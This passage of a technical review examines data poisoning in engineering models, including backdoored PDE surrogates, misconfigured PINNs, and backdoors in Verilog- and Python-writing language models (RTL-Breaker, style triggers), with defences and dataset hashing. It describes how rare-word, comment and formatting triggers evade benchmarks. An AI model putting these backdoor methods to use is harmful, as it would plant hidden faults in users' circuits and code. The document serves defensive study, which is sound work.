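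| No bump, with another case's wrong-parameter solution | 33.2% | 11.0% | 60.0% |

The bump has no effect on its own. Wrong solutions without the bump greatly reduce the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, because nothing marks which inputs should get which answer.

When Liu and Liang paired marked inputs with solutions from unrelated cases, the success rate was still 100%. At the higher diffusion rate most of the wave has died away, so a model that predicted an almost flat field for every marked input would be closer to the wrong solution than to the correct one, and would count as a success without having learned any physics. The measured error is consistent with this: the output was 102% away from the correct solution, and a flat field would be 100% away. Liu and Liang therefore accept a campaign as a real parameter switch only if the output is also close to the matching wrong solution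 and ordinary accuracy has held up.

### Where the attack fails

If the trigger is weak enough, the attack fails no matter how much poison the attacker adds. In the Burgers campaigns with the fivefold viscosity error, reducing the bump to a quarter of its height cut the success rate from 99.8% to zero when 5% of the pairs were poisoned. Even with 40% poisoned, the success rate was only 1%, and the error on ordinary inputs rose to 10.7%. The model's output for marked inputs lay about a third of the way from the right solution to the wrong one. This resembles the pump model that cannot distinguish altered records from clean ones and predicts an average.

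For Poisson's equation, the attack's success also depended on the amount of poison. In one set of FNO campaigns, 50 poisoned pairs with a strong bump gave a success rate of 2.7%, while 400 pairs with a somewhat weaker bump gave 96.3%. The size of the training set never varied, so these results don't distinguish the effect of the number of poisoned pairs from the effect of their share of the data.

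Some models also learned the backdoor less well than the FNO. On Burgers' equation, DeepONet reached a success rate of 100%, but its error on ordinary inputs was 22%, which a developer would probably notice. On Navier-Stokes, it reached 86.5% with half the data poisoned. At the smallest viscosity gap, its output for marked inputs was closer on average to the correct solution than to the attacker's in every campaign. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads the grid points in sequence, reached 66.5% on Burgers' equation. Liu and Liang adjusted the training budget separately for each model, so these results can't be used to rank the models by vulnerability.

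The practical danger depends on who puts the trigger into the input once the surrogate is in use. In the one-dimensional tests, the trigger was a bump about one grid spacing wide on a smooth field. Ordinary design work would be unlikely to produce it by chance, and Liu and Liang accept that a screen for unusual inputs might catch it. An attacker would therefore need some control over the inputs as well as the archive. That control would be unnecessary if the trigger occurred naturally in certain designs, but Liu and Liang tested only the artificial bump.

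### A wrong number in the equation

A physics-informed neural network, or PINN, can learn a flow without any solver archive. It takes a position, and a time if the flow is changing, and outputs the velocity and pressure there. The developer writes the governing equation into the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. If all the terms of the equation are moved to one side, an exact solution makes them add up to zero, and whatever remains for an inexact one is called the residual. The loss is

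loss = mean squared residual + mean squared error at the boundaries + mean squared error at the start

with the last term left out for steady flows. Developers often take a low loss as a sign that the network has the physics right.

That inference fails if the equation contains the wrong number, as McShannon and Dietrich showed in *Silent Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (June 2026). They trained PINNs on a standard test case, a square box of fluid whose lid slides sideways and makes the fluid circulate. The Reynolds number, Re, measures the fluid's momentum relative to its viscosity. In this problem, the viscosity in the equation is 1/Re, so doubling Re halves the viscosity. The team meant to model Re = 400 but trained some networks with Re = 800. The networks with the wrong value had a lower average loss (0.0071 compared with 0.0088), but their flow differed by 71% from that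 of the correctly configured networks.

They call this "physics parameter poisoning", but it corrupts a setting rather than a dataset. A typing mistake, a mix-up of units or an out-of-date configuration file would have the same effect without an attacker.

The two loss figures are less dramatic than they look. In October, in *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks* (McShannon and Dietrich, 2026), the same researchers reported that the losses at Re = 400 were within the normal variation between training runs. The wrong value therefore didn't reliably improve the loss, but the loss didn't reveal the error either. According to the June abstract, misconfigured models matched or beat the correct loss on all three equations tested, but the paper's table shows higher losses for every wrong setting on convection-diffusion (another name for advection-diffusion) and on the box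 at Re = 100. For convection-diffusion, the loss was up to four times the correct one, but that was still only 0.000025, which wouldn't look wrong to anyone who lacked the correct figure for comparison.

The 71% figure also needs some care because it compares one network with another, and PINNs trained on the box problem with identical settings can differ a great deal. For small changes to Re, some of the measured difference may come from the random starting point. Burgers' equation provides a cleaner test because its exact solution is known. According to the October paper, the wrong viscosities changed the networks' solutions to that equation by 0.6% to 8.0% and the exact solutions by 0.25% to 7.3%, so the networks had learned the equation they were given fairly accurately.

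The October paper also explains how a wrong setting can lower the loss. The residual can be written as *A* − ν*B*, where *B* collects the terms that viscosity multiplies and *A* collects everything else. If someone enters too small a ν, part of the residual shrinks even when the network fits no better, so comparing the raw losses of models with different parameters is misleading. In a test with Re = 600 in place of 400, the misconfigured network had the lower loss after 25,000 training steps. It no longer did when the researchers divided the residual by the size of *A* to remove the scaling effect. After further training with a more precise method, its raw loss was higher too.

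### Why six checks failed

In the June paper McShannon and Dietrich tried six ways to detect a wrong setting, and none worked in every case.

Two of them depend on knowing how a correct network would score, so a developer who has only the suspect network can't use them. The first tests how well the finished network satisfies the equation with the stated parameter. For a network trained at Re = 150 but documented as 100, the residual was 3.3 times that of a correct network. The second compares training losses, and at Re = 100 the misconfigured loss was 2.7 times higher. At Re = 400, the second fails even with a correct network for comparison, because the misconfigured loss is no higher than the correct one. Larger variation between runs also weakens the first at Re = 400.

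Two other checks train several networks and look for differences between them. Both failed because of random variation. In the first, three networks trained with the same wrong setting differed from one another more (a spread of 0.470) than they differed from the correct network (0.175). In the second, the team trained networks at Reynolds numbers 2%, 5% and 10% above and below the stated value. These networks differed from one another more than the suspect network differed from them.

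The fifth check tests whether as much fluid flows into each small region as flows out. This has to hold at every Reynolds number (Re), so the check can't identify the right one. The misconfigured networks broke the rule more than the correct ones when Re was 150 instead of 100, and less when it was 800 instead of 400.

Finally, the team froze the network and used gradient descent, the usual training method, to search for the Re that best fitted its output. The search stayed close to wherever it started. A likelier reason than the June paper's is that Re enters the equation as 1/Re, so at values around 100 a change of one unit barely alters the loss, leaving almost no slope to follow. The paper says the network's weights had absorbed the fit, but the weights were frozen and couldn't change during the search.

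### Recovering the parameter from the network

The check that did work was to freeze the trained network, calculate its residual for many values of the parameter, and find the value that gives the smallest residual. This needs no retraining or reference solution, and it works because a network trained at Re = 150 roughly satisfies the equation for Re = 150, even if its documentation lists another value. McShannon and Dietrich tried 31 values of Re on three networks correctly trained at Re = 100 and three trained at Re = 150. The residual was smallest between 100 and 105 for the first group and between 145 and 155 for the second. The sweep also recovered the wrong viscosity used in training for Burgers' equation and the wrong diffusion rate used for convection-diffusion.

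In October they replaced the sweep with a formula. At each of many points in the fluid, the network's output gives a value for *A* and a value for *B*. The viscosity that makes the sum of (*A* − ν*B*)² as small as possible is

ν̂ = Σ*AB* / Σ*B*²

For example, suppose there are only two points, with *A* = 0.10 and *B* = 10 at the first, and *A* = 0.21 and *B* = 20 at the second. The estimate is (1.0 + 4.2) / (100 + 400) = 0.0104, which corresponds to a Reynolds number of about 96. The two points give slightly different values because a trained network never satisfies its equation exactly. The estimate becomes less reliable as this misfit grows.

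To find out how small an error the formula can detect, they trained 300 correct networks on Burgers' equation and flagged any whose estimate was too far from the stated viscosity, given the estimate's uncertainty. The test wrongly flagged three of the 300. It caught every network whose viscosity was off by 2% or more, and nine of the 12 that were off by 1%.

The method works only if the developer knows which parameter might be wrong and has the rest of the equation right. The test compares the setting with the documentation, so it won't catch anyone who changes both together. It can also fail when the parameter shapes the network itself. McShannon and Dietrich tried the method on a simplified fluid equation used to study how solutions become infinite. The rate at which this happens determines both the equation and the network's design, and when the wrong rate went into both, they could not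 detect errors of up to 2%.

Comparing a model with an outside reference is a stronger test. Against a published benchmark for the sliding-lid flow, the network trained at Re = 150 had about twice the error of the correct network in one velocity component and 1.7 times the error in the other. The correct network was itself off by 19.7% in the second component, so it would have been a poor reference for judging other models.

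### Loss, smoothness and average error

The residual sweep would miss Liu and Liang's backdoor in a finished surrogate unless the tester happened to use inputs marked with the bump, because on ordinary inputs the surrogate solves for the intended parameter. An average error could also hide the backdoor. If one query in a hundred carried the bump, the poisoned advection-diffusion surrogate would have an average error of about 1.2%, even though its error would be 88% on that query and 0.3% on the other 99.

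Judging outputs by smoothness may even favour the wrong answer, because in all of Liu and Liang's main examples the wrong parameter is a higher viscosity or diffusion rate, which smooths the field. For six main examples, they compared the outputs for marked inputs with the solutions for both parameter values. Each output resembled one of the two solutions, though only loosely in the weakest example, which had an 18% error. None was closest to the solution for the intended value. They worked this out from error figures they already had, so the comparison shows that a detector should check outputs against the intended solution, but it doesn't test a working detector.

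A PINN's solution can be wrong despite a low residual, even when every parameter is correct. In *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks*, Musah (2026) trained pairs of networks on problems where a known relation defines one of the variables. One network in each pair had the relation built in, while the other had only a small penalty in its loss for breaking it. In 53 of 64 pairs, the network that broke the relation had the lower residual, so a developer who chose by residual would have picked the invalid solution. Musah notes that this is expected when the penalty is small, because breaking one rule makes it easier to satisfy another. *Comparison of Trefftz-Based PINNs and Standard PINNs Focusing on Structure Preservation* (2026) gives an example from heat flow in which the residual fell nearly to zero while the temperatures were far from the exact solution.

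Musah's remedy is to reject any network that breaks the defining relation, the boundary values or a balance that every valid solution must satisfy, before comparing residuals. This caught the invalid solutions but missed a different fault. Musah built a bias toward four whirlpools at chosen places into one network, then removed the force that was supposed to drive the flow. About 95% of the measured rotation remained, and the network passed every check with and without the force. Only comparing the two runs revealed that the whirlpools came from the network's design.

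A good score on clean tests is also a poor guide to how a surrogate will handle tampered inputs in use. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) found that such inputs could raise error from about 1.5% to between 37% and 63%.

The most important check on a solver archive is whether each solution belongs to its stated case and parameter. Rerunning a sample of entries would help, and so should signed parameter metadata, though Liu and Liang did not test the metadata.

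### Replications, materials and structures

No independent team appears to have repeated either study. Liu and Liang released their code and results, and they ran 59 of their campaigns on two different machines. The success rates differed by about half a percentage point on average, so the hardware seems to have made little difference, but this comparison doesn't test their choices of equations, triggers or datasets. McShannon and Dietrich's October paper usefully corrects their June one, but it isn't an independent check.

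Evidence on materials data is thinner. *Artificial Intelligence in Materials Science and Engineering* (2026), a review of the field, warns that poisoned data could lead a model to recommend unsafe formulations, but presents this as a possibility rather than an experimental finding. The nearest experimental work concerns molecules. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) considers a company that screens chemicals with a model trained on records from suppliers and public databases. Earlier attacks could produce molecules that make no chemical sense, which routine software would reject. In this attack, the trigger changes the molecule but keeps it chemically possible, so the poisoned record can pass the usual format and consistency checks. Staff who later saw the model make mistakes might blame noisy laboratory tests. The attack closely resembles Liu and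 Liang's, since both use poisoned records that are valid in form and false only in what they link together.

Models that predict a material's strength or conductivity output a number rather than a class, and *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) notes that researchers have paid little attention to poisoning in such models. Its attacks balance the damage they do against the risk of detection, and they got past existing defences. How well they worked depended heavily on how noisy the data was and how uncertain the model's predictions were. Fatigue test data could therefore be an attractive target, because apparently identical metal samples can last for very different numbers of load cycles, which would make a false result hard to spot.

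Work on structural monitoring, which uses sensors to look for damage in bridges and buildings, has concentrated on manipulated inputs to trained models, as in *Enhancing robustness of data-driven SHM models* (2024). No one has yet published an experiment that poisons the training records of such a model. The truck recordings in Dahme's study come fairly close, because they are also sensor data and the attacker targets one rare class.

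## What happens when a model learns from poisoned designs?

A simulation has one correct answer for each set of conditions, but a design problem usually has several. For example, a circuit that adds two numbers can be small and slow or large and fast, and either version gives the right sum. A model that writes designs learns from its examples which kind to produce. An attacker can therefore use examples that pass ordinary tests to teach it to produce an inferior design, or one that fails only in rare conditions. The strongest evidence comes from chip design.

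Language models for chip design mostly write code at the register transfer level, or RTL. This code describes registers, which store bits, and the logic that calculates their new contents at each clock tick. The models' developers rely heavily on public repositories for examples. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) describes a comparison in which models' Verilog passed simulation 83% to 88% of the time, while their code in a C-based hardware language passed only 3% to 10%. The paper attributes the gap partly to the larger supply of Verilog for training, which gives developers a good reason to collect whatever code they can find.

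### A metal shape that hides faults

Neural networks were checking chip layouts before language models wrote circuit code. A layout is a drawing of the metal shapes that a factory prints onto a wafer with light. The shapes are so small that the light bends around them, and some arrangements print badly, leaving wires broken or touching. Engineers call the places where this happens hotspots. Simulation can find hotspots but takes a long time, so researchers trained networks to recognise them in small pieces of layout called clips.

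Liu, Tan and colleagues first described a backdoor in such a network in a conference paper, *Poisoning the (Data) Well in ML-Based CAD*, and gave a fuller account in a journal article, *Training Data Poisoning in ML-CAD* (2020). Their attacker is a dishonest layout designer inside a chip company, who adds a small metal shape to clips that print correctly. The shape is of a kind already common in the company's layouts, and adding it can't break the factory's spacing rules or change what the circuit does. The designer can't choose the labels, because a simulator assigns them, so they keep only the clips that still obey the rules and that the simulator still finds free of faults. A network trained on these clips learns to associate the shape with safe layouts. When the designer later puts the shape beside a real hotspot, the network misses the fault.

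The team used about 177,000 clean clips, two networks and two trigger shapes. The smaller network missed 97% of hotspots marked with one shape and 96% of those marked with the other, and the larger network missed all of them. Both networks still found about 95% of unmarked hotspots. Adding about 5,300 poisoned clips, or 3% of the number of clean ones, was enough to make the larger network miss nearly all marked hotspots, while adding about 90 (0.05%) had almost no effect.

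Checking the labels doesn't expose this attack, because every label is correct. Rerunning the simulator would reveal the mismatched solutions in Liu and Liang's archive, but here it would only confirm the labels. The attack depends on a pattern across thousands of clips, in which the shape appears at one position in many safe layouts and hardly ever in faulty ones. An auditor would have to notice that an innocent-looking feature predicts the label too well. Liu and colleagues plotted the training clips by similarity and found the poisoned ones mixed in with the clean ones. Marked clips did form a separate group inside a backdoored network, but the team left open whether a defender could use this.

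They also tested a defence for a company that knows which team drew each layout. They divided the data among three imaginary teams, poisoned one team's share, trained a separate detector on each share and took a majority vote. The attack success rate fell to between 7% and 15%, with little change in accuracy on ordinary clips. The attacker controls one vote, so a mistake by either clean detector is enough to hide a hotspot. If each clean detector independently missed 5% of hotspots, at least one of them would miss 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the time, which is within the measured range. The defence depends on reliable records of who supplied what and on the poison staying in one share. Somebody who contributes to public repositories under several names could spread the poison across all three.

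### RTL-Breaker

A user can unknowingly trigger a backdoor in a code-writing model by typing an ordinary word in a request, whereas the layout attack requires someone to draw the trigger into the chip. Mankali, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) describe *RTL-Breaker* as the first study of such backdoors in hardware code models. They fine-tuned the language model Llama-3-8B on Verilog filtered from the VeriGen collection, with poisoned examples making up 4% to 5% of the total. For a memory circuit, they used four or five poisoned examples alongside 95 clean ones.

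A trigger that users type all the time would set off the backdoor too often, so the team counted the words in the training data to find rare ones. "Secure" and "robust" were among the rarest, although an engineer might well use either when asking for a circuit that matters. The team tried triggers in five positions:

| Position of the trigger | Circuit | Fault in the generated code |
|---|---|---|
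| A word in the request | Adder | Slower design |
| Words taken from a comment in the code | Priority encoder, which picks the most important active signal | Wrong output for one input pattern |
| The module's name | Arbiter, which shares a resource among several users | Unfair allocation for one pattern of requests |
| A signal's name | Buffer that returns data in the order it arrived | Loses one particular data value |
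| A clocking instruction | Memory | Returns a fixed wrong value from one address |

The team tested the models with VerilogEval, a benchmark that runs generated circuits in a simulator. Its usual measure of clean accuracy is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves on its first attempt. The team estimated this by generating ten answers to each problem and averaging the share that passed across all problems. The model with the poisoned arbiter achieved 97% of the clean model's score, and the model with the poisoned buffer achieved 95%.

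The benchmark missed these backdoors because its prompts contain few of the rare words that could serve as triggers. Even a tester who happened to use the trigger might not find the fault. The poisoned buffer loses only one of the 256 possible values of a byte, so 100 random bytes have about a 32% chance of including it. If the fault depended on one particular 32-bit value, random tests would almost never expose it. VerilogEval scores are also a doubtful measure of skill. Knechtel and colleagues, who all worked on RTL-Breaker, cite evidence that nearly all of the benchmark had leaked into the training data of most commercial models, so those models may be repeating memorized answers.

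Removing all comments from the training data would block a trigger hidden in them, but Mankali and colleagues found that this reduced pass@1 by a factor of 1.62. They report no attack success rates and say only that the backdoor worked reliably in their experiments. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) later reported success rates for three other models. With 5% of the training data poisoned and the word "security" as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 82% to 94% of VerilogEval prompts. The planted fault was different, a hidden register that copies the circuit's inputs, so this is evidence that the general method works but doesn't replicate the original cases.

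### A slow adder with the right answers

The adder is the most instructive of the five cases because the poisoned circuit makes no mistakes. Binary addition works like addition on paper, where each column gives a digit and sometimes a carry for the next column. Let *gᵢ* be 1 when both bits in column *i* are 1, so that the column creates a carry. Let *pᵢ* be 1 when exactly one of them is 1, so that the column passes on any carry it receives. The carry into the next column is then

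*cᵢ₊₁* = *gᵢ* OR (*pᵢ* AND *cᵢ*)

A ripple-carry adder works this out one column at a time. To add 7 and 1 in binary (0111 + 0001), it creates a carry in the first column and passes it through the next two before the fourth digit is right. A carry-lookahead adder avoids the wait by substituting each formula into the next. For example,

*c₂* = *g₁* OR (*p₁* AND *g₀*) OR (*p₁* AND *p₀* AND *c₀*)

depends only on the original inputs, so the circuit can calculate all the carries at once, at the cost of extra gates.

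When the request contained the word "arithmetic", the backdoored model wrote a slow ripple-carry adder instead of a faster one. A functional test applies two numbers, waits for the circuit to settle and checks the sum, so the slow adder would pass even if the tester tried all 256 pairs of four-bit numbers.

A timing analysis would measure the delay but flag it only if the circuit were too slow for the intended clock speed. The difference is small with four bits but grows with wider numbers, because every extra column adds delay. A reviewer reading the code would have little reason to suspect an attack, since ripple-carry adders are a standard textbook design and engineers often choose them to save space.

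Mankali and colleagues acknowledge that chip companies normally compare new code with a reference model before manufacture. This would catch many faults that change a circuit's output, so attackers would have to make such faults appear only under very rare conditions. A fault that affects only speed would pass the comparison.

### Three defences

Researchers proposed at least three defences in 2026, each for a different stage of a model's life. *SafeTune* (Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues, 2026) filters poisoned examples out of the training data and also rewords users' requests once the model is in use. Yang and colleagues leave a poisoned model as it is but change how it chooses each piece of code. *RTLGuard* (Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali, 2026) retrains the poisoned model with help from a smaller, trusted one.

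| Defence and model tested | Attack success without defence | Attack success with defence | Pass@1 without defence | Pass@1 with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeTune, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 94% | 33% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| SafeTune, CodeLlama-13B | 96% | 37% | 32.6% | 32.0% |
| Semantic Consensus Decoding, average of three models | 89.2% | 2.2% | 41.2% | 43.8% |
| RTLGuard, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 91% | 16% | 19.2% | 45.5% |
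| RTLGuard, CodeV-R1 | 68% | 16% | 29.5% | 31.4% |

All the pass@1 figures come from versions of VerilogEval. Each team made its own poison and counted successful attacks in its own way, so the table can't show which defence is best.

SafeTune describes a filter with two parts. The first converts each circuit into a graph of its data flow and uses a neural network to look for hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden inside a design. The second scores the wording of each prompt for suspicious phrases and replaces it with the paraphrase that seems safest. For their tests, Rezakhani and colleagues used ChatGPT to expand 70 Trojans in five designs, including two encryption circuits and a memory, into 2,500 examples. They measured attack success on 125 prompts.

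The filter alone only reduced the success rate from 94% to 91% in one model and from 96% to 94% in the other. Rewording users' requests, without filtering the training data, reduced the rates to 37% and 40%, so it accounts for most of the improvement. The paper doesn't report how many poisoned examples the filter missed, but a few dozen may have been enough to keep the success rate high, judging by Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments.

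This result is discouraging because the filter had learned from Trojans in the same generated collection as the ones it was supposed to catch. Attackers could also design Trojans to evade it. Knechtel and colleagues describe TrojanGYM, a system that repeatedly rewrites a Trojan until a graph-based detector misses it, and report that it succeeded 83% of the time. SafeTune doesn't test its filter against such Trojans or on circuits outside the five designs. Even with both layers, attacks on one of the five, a small processor, succeeded 72% of the time in one model and 64% in the other.

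Rewording prompts is a weak defense when the trigger is a meaningful word. In *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite prompts to make them safe. On VerilogEval, this reduced the attack's success rate to about 12% when the trigger was a meaningless string, but only to about 49% when it was the word "security". GPT-5 could replace "security" with "secure" or "safe", and the poisoned models often reacted to those words too.

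Their own method assumes that a trigger will probably be in words that don't affect what the circuit does. A small language model removes such words, so that a request for a "security 8-bit synchronous counter" in clean code becomes a request for an 8-bit synchronous counter. The main model then scores every possible next token twice, once with the full request and once with the shortened one. If *f* and *s* are the two scores for a token, its final score is

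*s* + *e*^(−β*D*) × (*f* − *s*)

where *D* is the typical difference between the two sets of scores (their root mean square difference) and β sets the strength of the defence. When the two sets agree, *D* is close to zero and the full request has its normal effect. With β at its default of 1.5, a *D* of 2 leaves only 5% of the difference, so the model almost ignores the words that were removed.

Yang and colleagues offer a proof that no trigger can push the scores beyond a fixed limit, because a stronger push also increases *D*. The proof assumes *D* equals the size of the push, which isn't true if the trigger affects only a few tokens. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, raising one token's score by 10 would give a *D* of about 0.03, and about 95% of the push would remain. The experiments are better evidence than the proof. They covered three triggers, three models and two benchmarks, but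 every attack planted the same two-line fault. On the second benchmark, ResBench, the headline success rate of 1.39% seems to include one model's results at a stronger setting, and the detailed results at the default setting average about 2.6%.

The defence did not visibly lower pass@1, but the team measured this on prompts that contained a trigger, so its effect on ordinary requests remains unknown. Two engineers checked 100 shortened requests and found that three had lost important information about the circuit.

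A trigger that is part of the specification would be much harder to remove. The team didn't test such triggers, but argues that they are impractical because rare requirements would seldom set off the backdoor and common ones would set it off too often. But two of RTL-Breaker's five triggers were of this kind. One was a signal name, and the other was an instruction to act on the falling edge of the clock. The small language model is supposed to keep details of interfaces and timing, so it would probably keep both triggers.

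**RTLGuard.** A company may download a finished model without knowing what its training data contained. In RTLGuard, the company first trains a small "teacher" model on clean examples it trusts (5,000 in the experiments). It then trains the suspect model on trusted examples with three goals: to write the correct code, to give each next token about the same probability as the teacher does, and to represent the code internally much as the teacher does. The company doesn't need to know the trigger.

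Much of the benefit came from the clean examples alone. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, they reduced the backdoor's success rate from 91% to 30%, and adding the teacher reduced it to 16%. This is more encouraging than the results of Hu and colleagues, whose backdoors survived clean training, although those backdoors were introduced during pretraining rather than fine-tuning, as this one was.

Rezakhani and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 10,000 examples, of which an unusually high 8,000 contained Trojans. This cut the pass@1 of CodeV-R1, a specialised Verilog model, from 57.1% to 29.5%. A company that tested such a model would probably reject it for poor performance before considering backdoors. RTLGuard then raised CodeV-R1's score only to 31.4%, although Qwen2.5-Coder-7B finished above its original 32.1%. The team doesn't report how often the models wrote Trojans without a trigger. After training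 on so many, the models may have done so for almost any request.

A language model judged whether each output contained a Trojan. For one model, a second judge from a different family gave the same success rate, and human checks agreed with the first judge more than 90% of the time. The team didn't test RTLGuard on RTL-Breaker's attacks, or on a model trained with only a small share of poisoned data, where the backdoor would be harder to notice.

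### Coding style as a trigger

All the prompt triggers in these experiments were words or strings that a defender could in principle find and delete. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the formatting of Python code as the trigger. Many programmers run a tool that adjusts spacing and line breaks to a standard style, and 68% of the leading Python projects examined in the paper enforce such a style. The attacker fine-tunes a model to complete code safely in most styles but to add a security flaw when the existing code follows one style. The programmer's formatting tool supplies the trigger, so nobody has to insert anything into the prompt.

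The most successful backdoor made the model omit proper input checks in 94.9% of test cases with the trigger style and 3.2% without it. On real programs chosen because they handled such inputs, the figures were 90.9% and 5.8%. On randomly chosen programs, the rate with the trigger fell to 46.8%, no doubt partly because many programs offer no opportunity for that flaw. A backdoor for a flaw in database queries succeeded on only 35.3% of relevant real programs.

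Telling the model to avoid the flaw did not change the 94.9% figure. In a smaller model, further training on 8,000 secure programs left the success rate at about 98%. The poisoned models scored between 2.5 and 11.6 percentage points lower than the original on a standard Python benchmark, a drop that users might not notice without the original for comparison.

Tran and colleagues assume that the attacker trains the whole model and then publishes it, so their study doesn't show that somebody could plant this backdoor by contributing files to a public repository. They also tested only Python. Standardising the spacing of collected Verilog, as Wang and colleagues do, would remove a formatting trigger from the training files, but it wouldn't help someone who downloads a model that already contains the backdoor.

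### CAD geometry, buildings and controllers

None of these experiments involved models that generate CAD geometry or building models, or that write code for industrial controllers, the computers that run pumps, valves and conveyor belts. Any conclusions drawn from them about such models are therefore inferences.

A model that turns written descriptions into CAD parts learns from pairs of text and geometry, so an attacker could hide a trigger word in the text, as in RTL-Breaker. The mechanical counterpart of the slow adder might be a bracket with a sharp inner corner that a careful designer would have rounded. The bracket would fit its bolts and form a closed solid, but stress would concentrate at the corner, and repeated loading might crack the bracket there. Testing for this would be harder than testing a circuit, because a developer with only the shape would first have to work out what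 the bracket was for.

Controller code is closer to Verilog, because developers can run it against a simulated plant. A program that ignores a pressure sensor under one rare combination of readings would be as hard to catch as the buffer that loses one byte. Building model files can record properties such as a door's fire rating as well as geometry, so a poisoned AI model might draw the door correctly but enter too high a rating.

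## What does hashing a dataset prove?

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice for datasets, produces a 256-bit hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one, so comparing hashes reveals any change.

There are far more possible files than hashes, so some files must share a hash. The function is useful only if nobody can find two such files. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) defines collision resistance as the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same hash. Finding such a pair by brute force takes about 2ⁿᐟ² attempts for a hash of *n* bits, or 2¹²⁸ for SHA-256, which is far more than is feasible. Finding a different file that matches an existing file's hash is much harder.

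Finding two files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function with a 160-bit output, should have required about 2⁸⁰ attempts, but cryptographers found shortcuts. In 2017, researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. A dishonest contributor could use such a pair to poison a dataset by submitting a harmless drawing, waiting for the maintainer to review and hash it, and then replacing it with a faulty one that has the same hash.

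MD5 is older and weaker than SHA-256 and SHA-512. *Trainwreck* (2023), a study of poisoning attacks that degrade image classifiers, recommends using one of those two and warns that an attacker might pad a poisoned file until its MD5 hash matches the original's. The known practical attacks on MD5 can't match the hash of someone else's file, because they require the attacker to prepare both files. They are still a risk for a public archive that accepts files from strangers, since a stranger could prepare both.

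### From four files to a million

If a maintainer hashes a whole archive as one long file, nobody can check a single drawing without downloading everything. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the files separately and combining the hashes in pairs.

Suppose a dataset has four files, and that hashes run only from 0 to 99 to keep the arithmetic small. The hashes of the files, called leaves, are 17, 42, 8 and 63. To combine two hashes, multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add the results and keep the last two digits:

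- 17 and 42 give 51 + 294 = 345, so 45.
- 8 and 63 give 24 + 441 = 465, so 65.
- 45 and 65 give 135 + 455 = 590, so 90.

The final value, 90, is the root. If someone alters the third file and its leaf becomes 9, the second pair gives 68 and the root becomes 11.

To show that the third file belongs to the dataset, the maintainer only has to supply 63 and 45, which together are called an inclusion proof. The developer hashes the file to get 8, combines it with 63 to get 65, and combines 45 with that to get 90. This toy rule would be easy to cheat, so a real tree uses a function such as SHA-256 at every step.

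Each extra level doubles the number of files a Merkle tree can hold. Twenty levels hold 1,048,576 files, so an inclusion proof for one file in a million needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A list of all the leaf hashes would take 32 megabytes. When a maintainer corrects one file, only the hashes from that leaf to the root change. An inclusion proof shows that a file is in the dataset, but not that the other files are harmless.

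### What each leaf has to cover

A Merkle tree can fail to reveal an attack if its leaves omit something, as in Dahme's experiment with vehicle sounds. Dahme turned each recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is over time, and trained a small image-recognition network on them. About 8,100 of the 9,600 recordings were of cars, so a model that always answered "car" would have been right 84.4% of the time.

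Dahme then relabelled some of the truck recordings as cars, and trained the network from three random starting points for each number of changed labels:

| Truck labels changed to "car" | Share of whole dataset | Overall accuracy | Unseen trucks classified as cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 87.6% | about 0% |
| 48 | 0.5% | 87.6% | 95.7% |
| 96 | 1% | 87.4% | 94.9% |
| 192 | 2% | 86.4% | 95.7% |

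Changing more than 48 labels barely changed how the model classified trucks, so fewer might have been enough. Judging by the published rates, the test set had only a few dozen trucks (37 out of 39, for example, is 94.87%). The top row adds to the doubt about the unchanged accuracy, because a clean model that got many trucks wrong must have mistaken them for something other than cars, such as buses.

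The attack changed no recordings, so a tree built from the sound files alone would have had the same root before and after it. Dahme therefore proposes this leaf for recording *i*:

ℓ*ᵢ* = SHA-256( id*ᵢ* ‖ *yᵢ* ‖ hash of sound file ‖ hash of spectrogram )

Here id*ᵢ* is the recording's identifier, *yᵢ* is its label, and ‖ joins the values end to end. Relabelling one truck changes its leaf and therefore the root. The training program recomputes the root before loading any data, and stops if it doesn't match.

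The leaf needs the identifier because other files use it to refer to the recording. If the leaf left it out, someone could swap the identifiers of two recordings without changing either leaf, and a table of test conditions would then list the wrong conditions for both. The fields also need fixed lengths or separators, because otherwise identifier 12 with label 3 would produce the same string as identifier 1 with label 23.

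Dahme's leaf doesn't specify whether a recording is for training or testing, although the preprint rates the files that hold this information as highly exposed to tampering. Those files need their own hash, which Dahme's wider design would provide by signing the output of every stage.

In a solver archive, each leaf should hash the case identifier, parameter value, starting field and solution together. If someone links a case to the solution for the wrong viscosity, as Liu and Liang did, that solution still matches its own hash. Only the combined hash would reveal the change.

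### Hash checks on downloads

Hashes also stop split-view poisoning, the swapping of files at listed web addresses, but only for people whose download program checks them. Carlini and colleagues studied ten datasets, two of which already published hashes. For each of those two, they examined the six most popular download scripts and found only one that could check the hashes. A program also has to check the hashes before it edits the files. *DataComp* (2023), a collection of image addresses and captions, includes a SHA-256 hash for each image as a safeguard against poisoning, but its standard download settings blur faces. If a developer hashed the saved files, pictures of people that had arrived intact would not match their published hashes.

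The main drawback is that the check also rejects files with harmless changes. Websites often resize, crop or re-encode pictures, and any of these changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of a dataset of 3.3 million images, downloaded in 2018, and tried the same addresses again in 2023. About 2.9 million still returned an image, but only 1.1 million of those matched the original hash. The check would have rejected 62% of the images still online and left a third of the original dataset. The team had searched this dataset for hijacked domains and found no attack, so nearly all of the 1.8 million altered images had probably changed for ordinary reasons.

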